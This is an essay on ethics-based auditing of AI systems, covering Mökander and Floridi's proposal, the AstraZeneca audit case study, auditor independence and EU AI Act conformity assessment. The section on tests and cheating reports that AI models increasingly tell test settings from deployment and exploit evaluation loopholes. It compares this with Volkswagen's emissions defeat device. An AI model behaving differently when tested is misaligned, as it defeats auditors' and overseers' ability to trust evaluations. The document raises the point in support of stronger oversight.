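# Ethics-based auditing of AI: Mökander and Floridi's proposal and its limits

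## How an ethics-based audit works and the limits its authors set

Ethics-based auditing is a proposed way of checking whether organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) keep to the ethical principles they profess. By 2019, more than 75 organisations, including governments, companies, universities and charities, had published guidelines for ethical AI, but following them was voluntary. The proposal responds to this problem. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) counted 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016.

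According to a common summary, these guidelines converge on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it). The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed this list in 2019. Jobin and colleagues arrived at a different five: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. They found beneficence in 41 of the 84 documents and freedom and autonomy in 34, so two of Floridi and Cowls's five principles appear in fewer than half. No principle appears in all 84, and the same word often means different things in different documents.

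Companies can agree on a principle such as "fairness" without settling what their programmers should do differently. In interviews, software developers have called ethics important in principle but remote from their daily work. Vague principles also leave room for ethics-washing, which Floridi calls "ethics bluewashing", where a company makes unsupported or misleading claims to appear more ethical than it is.

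In February 2021 Floridi and Jakob Mökander, both at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed auditing as a way to put principles into practice. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) describes a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a department or a technical system. A longer paper the same year, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi, 2021), developed the idea for software that makes judgements with little or no human intervention. The principles, laws or technical standards that the auditor judges against are the baseline, and the organisation whose conduct or systems are examined is the auditee.

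### The audit step by step

The auditee's management remains responsible for ethical conduct. It sets the organisation's goals and must ensure that the organisation's systems respect its values. The auditor verifies the auditee's claims about its systems and procedures, and ensures that enough documentation exists to answer a public authority or a person affected by a decision. Regulators monitor compliance on behalf of the government and the people the systems make decisions about. They can also standardise report formats and evaluation criteria.

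The auditor must work outside the auditee's normal chain of command. The audit can therefore be internal, carried out by a separate unit of the auditee, or external, by an outside body such as a contractor or a government agency.

Mökander and colleagues reviewed ten auditing frameworks and eight software tools, and found that the frameworks follow much the same sequence of steps. For example, a bank that uses software to decide on loans would first describe what the system is for. It would set the material scope, meaning the systems and processes the audit covers, and choose a baseline, such as its own published commitment to fairness. Someone would then have to turn "fairness" into criteria an auditor can check. The bank would also disclose which data it uses and which other parties are involved.

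At this point the auditor examines the system in three ways. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind the decisions, in this case why the bank scores applicants this way at all. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit examines who gets refused, how often, and with what consequences. Mökander and colleagues want all three in one procedure because developers and auditors had tended to use the available tools in isolation. A tool such as SHAP, for instance, calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction, but it may not reveal that a seemingly neutral input, such as a postcode, stands in for ethnicity.

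The auditor and the bank then weigh the system's benefits against the remaining risks and record their findings and reasons. The developers use the findings to redesign the system, and after an interval the cycle starts again.

Mökander and Floridi set five criteria for a successful ethics-based audit. It should be continuous, since a system's behaviour can change after release. It should be holistic, treating the software as part of a larger organisation and comparing it with the available alternatives (in the bank's case, perhaps the loan officers the software replaced). It should be dialectic, meaning that it runs as a conversation in which the auditor makes sure people have asked the right questions. It should be strategic, fitting the organisation's policies and its staff's incentives so that doing the right thing is easy. Finally, it should be design-driven, feeding back into how engineers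 build the system.

The longer paper adds that audits should be traceable, with named responsibilities and documented decisions, and accountable, with proportionate sanctions for unethical behaviour. When a system fails, Mökander and colleagues would revoke the licences of both its owner and its auditor, which presupposes that somebody issues licences. They also concede that no audit is likely to meet all seven criteria at once.

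Mökander and colleagues hope that ethics-based audits will give executives better information, provide explanations that help people contest decisions, detect harm earlier and make accountability clearer. An authorised auditor can also inspect sensitive material without the auditee having to publish it. Mökander and colleagues call these advantages potential and far from guaranteed. They base their argument on a reading of the literature and offer no measured comparison of audited and unaudited organisations.

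### Baselines and breadth

By 2023, the term "AI audit" had come to cover many different activities. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) sorted them in two ways. One is by baseline. With a legal baseline, the auditor checks whether a bank, for example, complies with laws against discrimination in lending. With a technical baseline, the auditor compares the system with specifications for accuracy, robustness or safety. An ethics-based audit uses voluntary principles, either the organisation's own or a set from a body such as the OECD, and concerns what the organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law.

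Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. In a narrow audit, the auditor feeds the system many inputs and studies the outputs. This is a technical audit, which inspects or tests the system itself. In a broad audit, the auditor examines how the organisation builds and supervises its systems: how it trains staff, assembles data, tests models before release and monitors them afterwards. An audit that covers only procedures, roles and records, not code or outputs, is a process audit.

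An audit against any baseline can be narrow or broad. An auditor might submit made-up loan applications to see whether a bank breaks discrimination law (legal and narrow), or read the minutes of the bank's model-approval committee to see whether anyone applied its fairness principle (ethics-based and broad). Mökander's example of an ethics-based audit is that of the drug company AstraZeneca, which hired an outside auditor in 2021 to check its use of AI against its own published principles.

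Outsiders can often run a narrow audit without the auditee's permission, but the results may not show why a system discriminates. A broad audit can trace the cause to poor training data or careless testing, but it needs the auditee's cooperation, and a bad model can still have good records. Mökander concludes that workable audits need elements of both. He also admits that legal, technical and ethics-based audits overlap in practice, since an auditor usually needs technical evidence to show that a system is lawful.

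### The sixteen constraints

Mökander and Floridi listed sixteen difficulties when they published their proposal, which was unusually candid for people recommending a new governance tool. The table gives them all in shortened form.

| Type | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about high-level principles; values conflict and force trade-offs; the wider effects of complex systems are hard to quantify; simplified explanations lose information |
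| Technical | AI systems can be opaque and hard to interpret; audits expose data integrity and privacy to risk; linear compliance checks do not fit agile software development; tests may not indicate real-world behaviour |
| Economic and social | Audits may burden some sectors or groups more than others; ethical alignment has to be balanced against incentives for innovation; audits are vulnerable to adversarial behaviour; AI's transformative effects make it hard to know what should trigger an audit; audits may reflect and reinforce existing power structures |
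| Organisational and institutional | It is unclear who audits whom; auditors may lack access or information; AI systems cross national jurisdictions |

The commentary lists transformative effects as a limit because they make audits hard to trigger, while the appendix to the longer paper lists them because they challenge notions of human dignity. The body of the longer paper explains the concern better. Automated systems nudge people's preferences, and people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, so the systems being audited may gradually change the norms that auditors measure them against.

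The list came from a desk study that reviewed 122 articles and reports together with the frameworks and tools. It held up fairly well in a real organisation. After a year of fieldwork at AstraZeneca, Mökander revised it to eighteen entries in the doctoral thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023). The revised version no longer lists the balance between ethics and innovation separately. It adds three mundane difficulties: organisations struggle to define the material scope, audits require money and staff time, and employees may have little interest in them.

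### Two rules for one loan decision

Of the sixteen limits, the conflict of values is the only one that better auditing cannot remove. For example, suppose the invented bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people each. In the first group 60 would repay, and in the second 30 would. Suppose also that the bank can predict perfectly who would repay.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give precise definitions of two fairness rules that the bank might adopt. Write $A$ for the applicant's group (0 or 1), $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

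$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

With its perfect predictor, the bank approves 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second. Everyone in both groups who would repay gets a loan, so the bank satisfies equal opportunity. It fails demographic parity because the approval rates are 60% and 30%.

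If the bank approves 45 people in each group, the approval rates match. But in the first group, at most 45 of the 60 good applicants (75%) can get a loan. In the second, all 30 good applicants can get one, and at least 15 of the people approved will default. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw in demographic parity, because the requirement rules out the ideal predictor.

The bank could satisfy both rules by approving 60 people in each group. It would then lend to every good applicant, but also to 30 people in the second group who will default. If it makes no bad loans and approves the same share $t$ of good applicants in each group, it makes $60t$ and $30t$ loans, which are equal only if it lends to nobody ($t=0$). The two fairness rules therefore clash because the bank also wants its loans repaid, and somebody has to decide which of these three requirements to relax.

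An auditor can use simple arithmetic to check whether the bank followed either rule, but not to decide which rule it should have adopted. The example makes that choice look more one-sided than it is. A defender of equal approval rates could reply that the gap between 60 and 30 may itself come from past unfairness, and that a rule which takes repayment as given carries that unfairness forward.

The recorded outcome can also be the wrong one to measure. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, describe a widely used American health algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Its designers had used healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need, and people with poor access to care spend less. The algorithm looked fair when measured against spending, so an auditor who used that measure would have passed it.

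Mökander and colleagues accept that auditing does not settle the normative question of how to choose among conflicting values. An organisation may adopt any coherent and justifiable set of principles, and the auditor checks its conduct against that set. They think it matters most that the organisation states its choice openly and defends it in public. Audits can reveal hidden trade-offs and help people reach resolutions that are "at least publicly defensible".

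This position is coherent, but it limits what a favourable verdict means. Two competent auditors could examine the bank's perfect predictor and reach opposite conclusions, one using equal opportunity and the other demographic parity. A customer who hears that the bank "passed an ethics-based audit" learns very little without also knowing the baseline, because the verdict is about consistency with it. Mökander and colleagues accept that auditing is not good in itself and is not enough to ensure good outcomes, which also depend on justifiable values and sincere intentions. The requirement that values be justifiable matters a great deal, since no step in the procedure makes anyone responsible for rejecting a baseline that is coherent but poor.

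Ratti and Graves add that a company and its external auditor may understand "respect for autonomy" differently, and that even if they agree, it is unclear what inside an algorithm would show that the principle is there. The second problem counts against the 2021 commentary's claim that audits help to identify the values "embedded in a system". It matters less for a process audit, where the auditor can check whether the bank did what it promised, such as consulting applicants or testing for unequal refusal rates before release. The first problem applies to both kinds of audit, and the only answer to it is to write down the criteria before the audit begins.

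### Tests, cheating and access

Mökander and Floridi expected the technical constraints to loosen as research progressed. Five years on, progress in closing the gap between tests and real use has been discouraging. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI, meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The longer paper's remedy was to supplement laboratory tests with continuous auditing of live systems. That is sensible, though it means some harm may occur before anyone detects it.

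A test predicts even less when the system being tested can detect it. Mökander and colleagues illustrate adversarial behaviour with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, so the deception continued through years of official testing.

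People at Volkswagen decided to cheat and wrote the software to do it, but an AI system's test results can be misleading even if no one decided to cheat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Auditors would have to consider this risk even if they completely trusted the auditee.

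Access is a more ordinary obstacle. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and an audit can require more staff and computing power than the auditor has. Sometimes the necessary data do not exist. If the invented bank doesn't record which group its applicants belong to, nobody can calculate either approval rate or tell whether the groups are treated unequally. Mökander and colleagues therefore think audits depend on strong regulatory compulsion or the auditee's cooperation. Even full records of decisions and outcomes may not be enough. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests using only the statistics of groups, predictions and outcomes cannot distinguish certain situations that people might judge very differently, because different causes can produce identical numbers. To distinguish them, the auditor needs to know what the inputs mean and how they relate to one another, which usually requires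 access to the system's design.

### Who audits whom

In 2021, there was no settled answer to who had the standing to demand access. Mökander and colleagues note that both internal auditors and professional firms face doubts about their objectivity, and that industry can use its superior knowledge to obtain weaker standards. They write that an audit will only be as good as the institution backing it.

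Mökander and Floridi want to prevent power from passing from the courts to private actors, but they also fear that very strict laws would stifle innovation. To avoid both, they propose that governments authorise independent agencies to conduct the audits, while the state keeps the ultimate power to impose sanctions. In the longer paper, they compare such an agency with the US Food and Drug Administration, which tests and approves medicines before patients receive them.

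An agency with legal powers would address several of the sixteen constraints at once. It would settle who audits, and it could compel disclosure and punish companies that rig their tests. But it could not make laboratory tests predict behaviour in the field, and a national agency would still face companies that operate internationally.

The remedy also fits poorly with the rest of the proposal. An ethics-based audit concerns conduct beyond what the law requires, and the auditee may choose its own principles. If an agency can punish the bank for falling short of those principles, a prudent bank will adopt undemanding ones. If the agency chooses the principles instead, they begin to work like law, and the bank largely loses the freedom to pick a baseline, which Mökander and colleagues count among the approach's advantages. Neither of the 2021 papers resolves this. Two years later, Mökander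 reported in the thesis that no institutional ecosystem had yet emerged that could conduct ethics-based audits and verify claims that a system had undergone one.

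## The AstraZeneca audit and the problem of independence

When AstraZeneca hired its auditor in 2021, researchers had published few case studies of how companies carried out ethics-based audits. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent its audit. AstraZeneca has more than 76,000 employees and uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity.

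### From principles to audit

In November 2020 AstraZeneca's board published its principles for data and AI. They state that AI systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. Each business area could set up its own AI governance as long as it respected these principles.

The company also provided some central support. A compliance document breaks each principle into more specific commitments. Under "fair", for instance, the company says it will try to use "robust, inclusive datasets". An online playbook guides staff through developing, testing and deploying AI systems. A new board reviews high-risk uses, and an internal advisory service helps project teams apply the principles.

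The audit followed in the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and an outside professional services firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi signed a non-disclosure agreement and do not name the firm. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then examined selected AI projects in depth. They interviewed key decision-makers and read samples of documentation, but did not review source code, datasets or model outputs. This was therefore a process audit with no technical component, which surprised some staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

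Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because a process audit requires less access to proprietary material than a code audit and can improve the procedures that shape future systems. They concede, however, that an audit without technical elements cannot verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time, and these are the effects that matter most to a patient.

The auditors asked staff open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust, instead of working through a yes/no checklist. According to Mökander and Floridi, the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts debated how to measure a model's properties. The 2021 proposal called for this kind of conversation. But an auditor who helps a client choose its measures is partly acting as a consultant, and may later have to judge the client by those same measures.

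The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. Those hours were employees' time and came on top of the auditor's fee, according to *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper with three co-authors from AstraZeneca. That is equivalent to three or four people working full time for 14 weeks. About four full-time staff also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

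These are modest amounts for a company with annual revenue of $26 billion, though a small firm would find them harder to afford. Mökander and Floridi argue that such spending can pay for itself, since a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in testing than in design. The AstraZeneca auditors inspected no software, so any such saving would depend on better procedures leading developers to catch problems earlier, which the study did not measure.

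### What the researchers found

Mökander and Floridi attended weekly meetings, all online because of the pandemic, and read working documents. They also interviewed 18 people, some more than once, for one to two hours each time. They took notes instead of recording the interviews, to make people feel comfortable.

Much of the difficulty was deciding what the principles applied to. The internal audit department worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden methods they had used safely for years. One manager insisted, "We are not doing any AI projects", and described the work as large-scale analytics with standard statistics.

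AstraZeneca stopped looking for a precise definition and instead listed examples in its playbook. A t-test, which checks whether the difference between two groups' averages could easily be due to chance, is outside the material scope when an analyst runs it during data analysis. An automated statistical test is within scope if it informs decisions that affect people, such as which patients go into which arm of a clinical trial, even though the mathematics may be the same. The company then rates each system within scope as low, medium or high risk, depending on the harm it could do and how far it makes decisions without human judgement.

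This solution was practical, but it made it difficult to compile a full list of the company's AI systems. Without a full list to sample from, the auditors depended on the business to identify and select the projects for in-depth review. A company could use that arrangement to steer auditors towards its best-run projects, though nothing in the case study suggests that AstraZeneca did.

Departments also understood risk differently. People in research and development (R&D), many of whom work with patients or their data, tended to think of harm to patients, while people in the Commercial function thought of financial and contractual risks. A "medium-risk" rating could therefore mean different things in the two departments.

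The two papers differ somewhat on how uniform audits should be. In the case study, Mökander and Floridi recommend uniform procedures for checking legal compliance and locally adapted ones for exploring risk. In the companion paper, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues doubt that a multinational can always audit its whole business against the same legal standards, because laws vary by country and sector. They prefer company-wide risk audits in which each business area explains and justifies its own approach.

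Some of the evidence the auditors needed was held outside the company. When they asked how one system's training data had been produced, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data", and referred them to an external partner. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained the systems they sold. The auditors could therefore check the commitment to inclusive datasets only for systems that AstraZeneca had trained itself. Mökander and Floridi warn that if the rules are stricter for in-house systems, managers may outsource their riskiest projects. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing procedures and contracts.

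Writing the principles took more than six months and spreading them through the company another year, and some parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document when the audit took place. The most encouraging finding is that the approaching audit gave managers a reason to discuss the principles with their teams, and business areas a reason to develop procedures they could show an auditor. Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was taking up too much attention.

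This benefit came before the auditors had reported anything, so it depended on staff expecting scrutiny, not on how good the scrutiny was. It might fade if staff learned that a poor result had no consequences.

### What the case study cannot show

Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the challenges of an audit, not to measure its effects on AI systems, and they did not compare AstraZeneca with a similar company that had no audit. The study therefore cannot show whether any AstraZeneca system became fairer, safer or easier to explain. Neither paper reports the auditor's overall verdict, its recommendations or what the company did in response. The audit's results were intended for decision-makers inside AstraZeneca.

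Mökander and Floridi expect other large companies to face similar challenges, and call AstraZeneca "highly representative" of firms that have adopted AI principles. But the companion paper describes the drug industry as unusually well placed to pioneer AI governance, because it has long handled sensitive data and already has procedures for managing risks. This is a reason to doubt that AstraZeneca is representative. If it struggled to list its AI systems, companies with weaker record-keeping will probably struggle more.

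The research also has an independence problem. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the university administered and paid out the money. The companion paper describes a team that "helped guide and coordinate" the programme it assesses. In the preprint of that paper, Mökander and colleagues explain that the three AstraZeneca employees shaped and drove the programme while the two academics observed it. They disclose these ties, and Mökander and Floridi say they agreed clear boundaries with the company and checked what employees told them against other sources. The case study also includes unflattering details, such as the missing supplier data, so it doesn't read like publicity. Even so, its account of the obstacles deserves more weight than its view that businesses have "clear incentives" to adopt such audits.

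### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Mökander and Floridi call the audit "external" and the auditor an "independent third party". Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), distinguish first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by people with no contractual relationship to the company. By these definitions, however, AstraZeneca's was a second-party audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, classify any auditor with a contract as internal.

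The disagreement has practical consequences, because "third-party audit" suggests an independence that a paid contractor may not have. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe two companies that sell software for screening job applicants. One, pymetrics, paid academics to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. They published their full methods and results, but many researchers signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics had marketed the work as a third-party audit after funding it and supplying several co-authors. The other, HireVue, hired a specialist auditing firm. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

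The 2021 proposal required only that the auditor stand outside the normal chain of command, a test that Mökander and Axente (2021) also use. Mökander and Floridi add that outsiders can counter the confirmation bias that may stop internal auditors from noticing critical flaws. These are good reasons to separate auditors from the engineers whose work they review, but they don't address the auditor's dependence on the company as a client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites precedents from other fields in which auditors were compromised because the auditee selected, paid or employed them.

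AstraZeneca chose and paid its auditor, helped to select the projects, wrote the criteria and was the audience for the results. Wu (2024), who criticises the audit for working down from abstract principles, credits the auditor with turning "fair" into more specific statements. But according to the case study, those statements came from AstraZeneca's own compliance document. Ethics-based auditing allows an organisation to set its own criteria, but the auditor then has little control over how demanding the audit is.

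An audit can have value even when the client pays for it. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those auditors work under detailed rules on what they must examine and report. The AstraZeneca auditors had no comparable rules. The useful safeguards for an outsider would have been a sample chosen by the auditor and a published report.

### Ethics-washing and empty ritual

Critics feared that companies would use audits mainly to improve their image. In March 2021, a month after Mökander and Floridi's proposal appeared, the sociologist Mona Sloane warned in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* that audits could become "toothless reputation polishers" and, worse, could legitimise technologies that rest on pseudoscience and should not exist. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) defines "audit-washing" as the use of inadequate audits to excuse problematic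 or illegal practices.

The AstraZeneca case gives limited support to this objection. The company acknowledged gaps to the auditors and spent considerable staff time on an exercise for internal use, which is more than publicity alone would require. But Mökander and Floridi observe that publishing voluntary principles strengthens the company's brand, and the public can now learn that an audit took place but not how well the company did. A company with worse motives could have followed the same procedure. Sloane's point about pseudoscience also holds, because auditors who do not look at a system's outputs cannot confirm that it works.

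Mökander accepts much of this. In the thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander writes that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify without a shared understanding of what an audit involves, and may create "a false sense of security". Mökander proposes being realistic about what audits can do and developing better procedures. This should help companies that want to behave well, but it offers little protection against others, which can still choose a weak procedure and keep the results private.

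In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, and so provide comfort more than information. This objection applies even to sincere companies, and AstraZeneca's auditors did check the control systems and not the AI. Mökander and Floridi argue in defence that good procedures lead to better systems. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it. A follow-up that tested a few systems before and after the audit would have been a much stronger reply to Power.

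Wu makes the related complaint that interviews and official documents collected afterwards leave out the options developers considered and rejected. Wu proposes that observers record decisions as developers make them. This could reveal more than a document review, but it would require a trained observer in the development team and add to the costs.

### Do audits change anything?

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing or related work, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Of the auditors who answered, 80% had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. Among 43 auditors asked about their needs, 28 lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only four supplied a link to results. Several cited client confidentiality, although 82% agreed in principle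 that at least some documentation should be public.

Auditors with no contract can publish what they like, and some have achieved visible results. Birhane and colleagues credit the British legal non-profit Foxglove with helping to reverse an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams and to halt another that sorted visa applications. They found that the effects of audits by the three consultancies they examined closely were mostly unclear or unstated. The comparison is a little unfair, because campaigning groups publicise their victories while consultancies may have to keep quiet about a client's improvements. But that secrecy also means nobody can credit the consultancies with success.

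The survey gives only weak support to the usual argument for hiring an auditor, which is that a contract brings better access. No first-party auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did. The groups were very small, so the difference between second-party and third-party auditors means little. A contract evidently does not guarantee access, and an auditor who accepts a contract without access may lose independence and gain little in return.

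Interviews with other auditors suggest that AstraZeneca's experience was fairly typical. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people from 23 private-sector organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Many of the interviewees' clients lacked basic inventories of their models or could not trace their data. One external auditor said, "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits."

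Schiff and colleagues found three main weaknesses. Auditors mostly dealt with technical teams, risk specialists and executives, and seldom consulted the public or vulnerable groups. Few had clear criteria for a successful audit, and some were surprised by the question. Almost every audit produced a technical report, but nearly always for readers inside the company. External auditors often hoped for more work from the same client, and many interviewees doubted whether they were doing "true" auditing.

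Their audits also covered fewer subjects than AstraZeneca's, concentrating on bias, privacy and explainability. But some of these auditors tested or even rebuilt models, which AstraZeneca's did not. One said that removing 20 input variables from a client's model and adjusting its settings had greatly reduced the difference in outcomes between groups. The AstraZeneca study could not detect direct effects of this sort, although the evidence for this one is the auditor's own account.

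Schiff and colleagues conclude that most external audits do not yet meet the standards of independence, competent evidence-gathering and open reporting expected in other fields. But they think it is too early to call this a failure, because auditors are helping clients build records and turning vague rules into workable procedures. That was a fair judgement of a young industry in 2022, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the reports stay private. More recently, *Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) describes current fairness audits as "legitimation theater", though it argues from existing work rather than new fieldwork inside companies.

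Most of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed expected companies to commission audits mainly because of regulation. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure, and 95% wanted the law to require audits for at least some systems.

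## From voluntary audits to legal requirements in Europe and the United States

The European Commission had already drafted a law of the kind these respondents wanted. Its proposal of 21 April 2021 for an Artificial Intelligence Act rarely mentioned audits, but Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read it as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system described in other terms. When the law sets the standard, a company can no longer choose principles it will easily meet, and an authority can fine it for falling short, but the company can still end up assessing its own compliance.

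### The draft Act as an auditing system

The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposed few requirements on most systems. Most of its rules applied to "high-risk" systems, including software for recruitment, school admissions and credit scoring. The main duties fell on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market. Before release, the provider had to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system met the Act's requirements. After release, it had to collect and review data on the system's performance, a duty called post-market monitoring.

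Mökander and colleagues matched these duties to the kinds of audit in the ethics-based proposal. The conformity assessment has elements of a functionality audit and a code audit, and monitoring adds an impact audit. The invented bank, for example, would check the purpose and design of its loan software before launch, then track who is refused a loan.

The draft also supplied some of the institutions that voluntary auditing lacked. National authorities would designate and supervise notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out conformity assessments. This resembles Mökander and Floridi's suggestion that governments authorise independent auditors. But most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems would never deal with a notified body, because they could assess themselves under the draft. The Commission reasoned that providers were best placed to intervene early in development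 and that expertise in auditing AI was still scarce. To discourage cheating, it proposed fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for giving the authorities misleading information.

Mökander and colleagues supported the draft overall but found seven gaps. Some of the draft's language was too abstract for an auditor to apply. For example, it required training data to be "free of errors", a standard few real datasets meet. Its scope was hard to defend, since the definition of AI included decades-old statistical methods while the list of high-risk uses omitted insurance pricing. Terms such as "subliminal techniques" had no clear meaning. The draft also lacked practical instructions, such as how long to keep a system's logs or how often notified bodies should re-audit a provider.

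The draft encouraged companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk systems but made nobody responsible for checking whether companies followed them. Mökander and colleagues suggested an independent entity that would authorise ethics-based auditors to do this. The draft also did not help providers choose between conflicting values, so the bank would have faced the same dilemma over its two lending rules under the law. Finally, providers would mostly check themselves and would not have to show the public how they did so. Mökander and colleagues proposed publishing the assessment process, including the trade-offs, or having independent auditors periodically inspect providers' quality management.

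Legislators later closed some of the easier gaps. The adopted Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and covers the pricing of life and health insurance. It still allows self-assessment, which is the most important gap for anyone deciding whether to trust the result.

### capAI: a manual for self-assessment

In March 2022, Floridi, Holweg and four colleagues, including Mökander, published version 1.0 of *capAI*, a procedure for providers required to assess their own systems. *capAI* presents ethics-based auditing as a way to carry out the legal assessment, arguing that a provider who follows ethical norms will also deal with the main problems of privacy, bias and explainability. That is optimistic, because a company can treat people fairly and still fail to keep the records the law requires.

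The procedure begins with an internal review protocol, which covers a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At each stage, the provider checks whether it knows of possible failures and has the resources to prevent, respond to and correct them.

At the design stage, for example, the invented bank would record what its credit score is for and which of its values apply. The protocol requires explicit statements wherever a trade-off arises, so the bank would have to write down whether "fair" means equal approval rates or equal treatment of applicants who would repay, which gives a later reviewer something definite to check. The record becomes part of the bank's technical documentation, and a summary can go into the public scorecard. The bank continues this exercise as it builds, tests, runs and eventually withdraws the model.

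The provider then produces a summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems, covering the system's purpose, functionality and performance. It may also choose to publish an external scorecard on the system's purpose, values, data and governance. The full review stays confidential unless, for instance, it comes out in a legal dispute, so an outsider would see only the provider's own summary.

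This is hard to reconcile with the promise of an "independent" assessment. *capAI* states that auditing presupposes that the auditor is operationally independent of the auditee, yet its main users are providers assessing their own products. A large company could assign the review to a separate unit, but a small one may not have the staff to do so.

The procedure was also written for a draft of the Act. It was supposed to receive regular updates, but SSRN, a repository for research papers, lists its last revision as July 2022, two years before the Act entered into force. SSRN also lists 24,195 downloads, which is high for a 91-page manual and shows interest, but doesn't show how many people have used it. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so no provider has had to complete an assessment under them. Anyone who uses the manual now would need to check each step against the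 adopted text.

### Who assesses what under the adopted Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces the routes that different systems take under Article 43. The route depends largely on whether a use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk applications, or whether the AI is part of a product that other EU safety laws already regulate. The table includes the changes made in 2026.

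| High-risk system | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as education, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies the official technical standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, with AI requirements added |
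| AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector's own law requires; legislators have still to add most AI requirements |

The European Commission's *Article 43* confirms that providers in the first row use "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, describes the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation. The Act does not require a separate unit to do this, so in this respect it is less strict than Mökander and Floridi, who wanted even an internal auditor to be outside the normal chain of command.

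Assessment by an outside body is closer to an external audit. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system. The provider can normally choose its notified body, so the objection to client-paid auditors applies here too. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, a public authority acts as the notified body.

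Providers also judge whether the high-risk rules apply to their Annex III systems. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgement.

Jacobs and colleagues mainly criticize the rules for AI in regulated products. Such a system counts as high-risk only if the product's own safety law requires a third-party assessment. Legislators mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind, so the test can miss dangers that the AI adds. Custom-made medical software is the clearest example. Medical software whose errors could cause death normally needs outside assessment, but a custom-made version that is not an implant does not, so it avoids the Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this.

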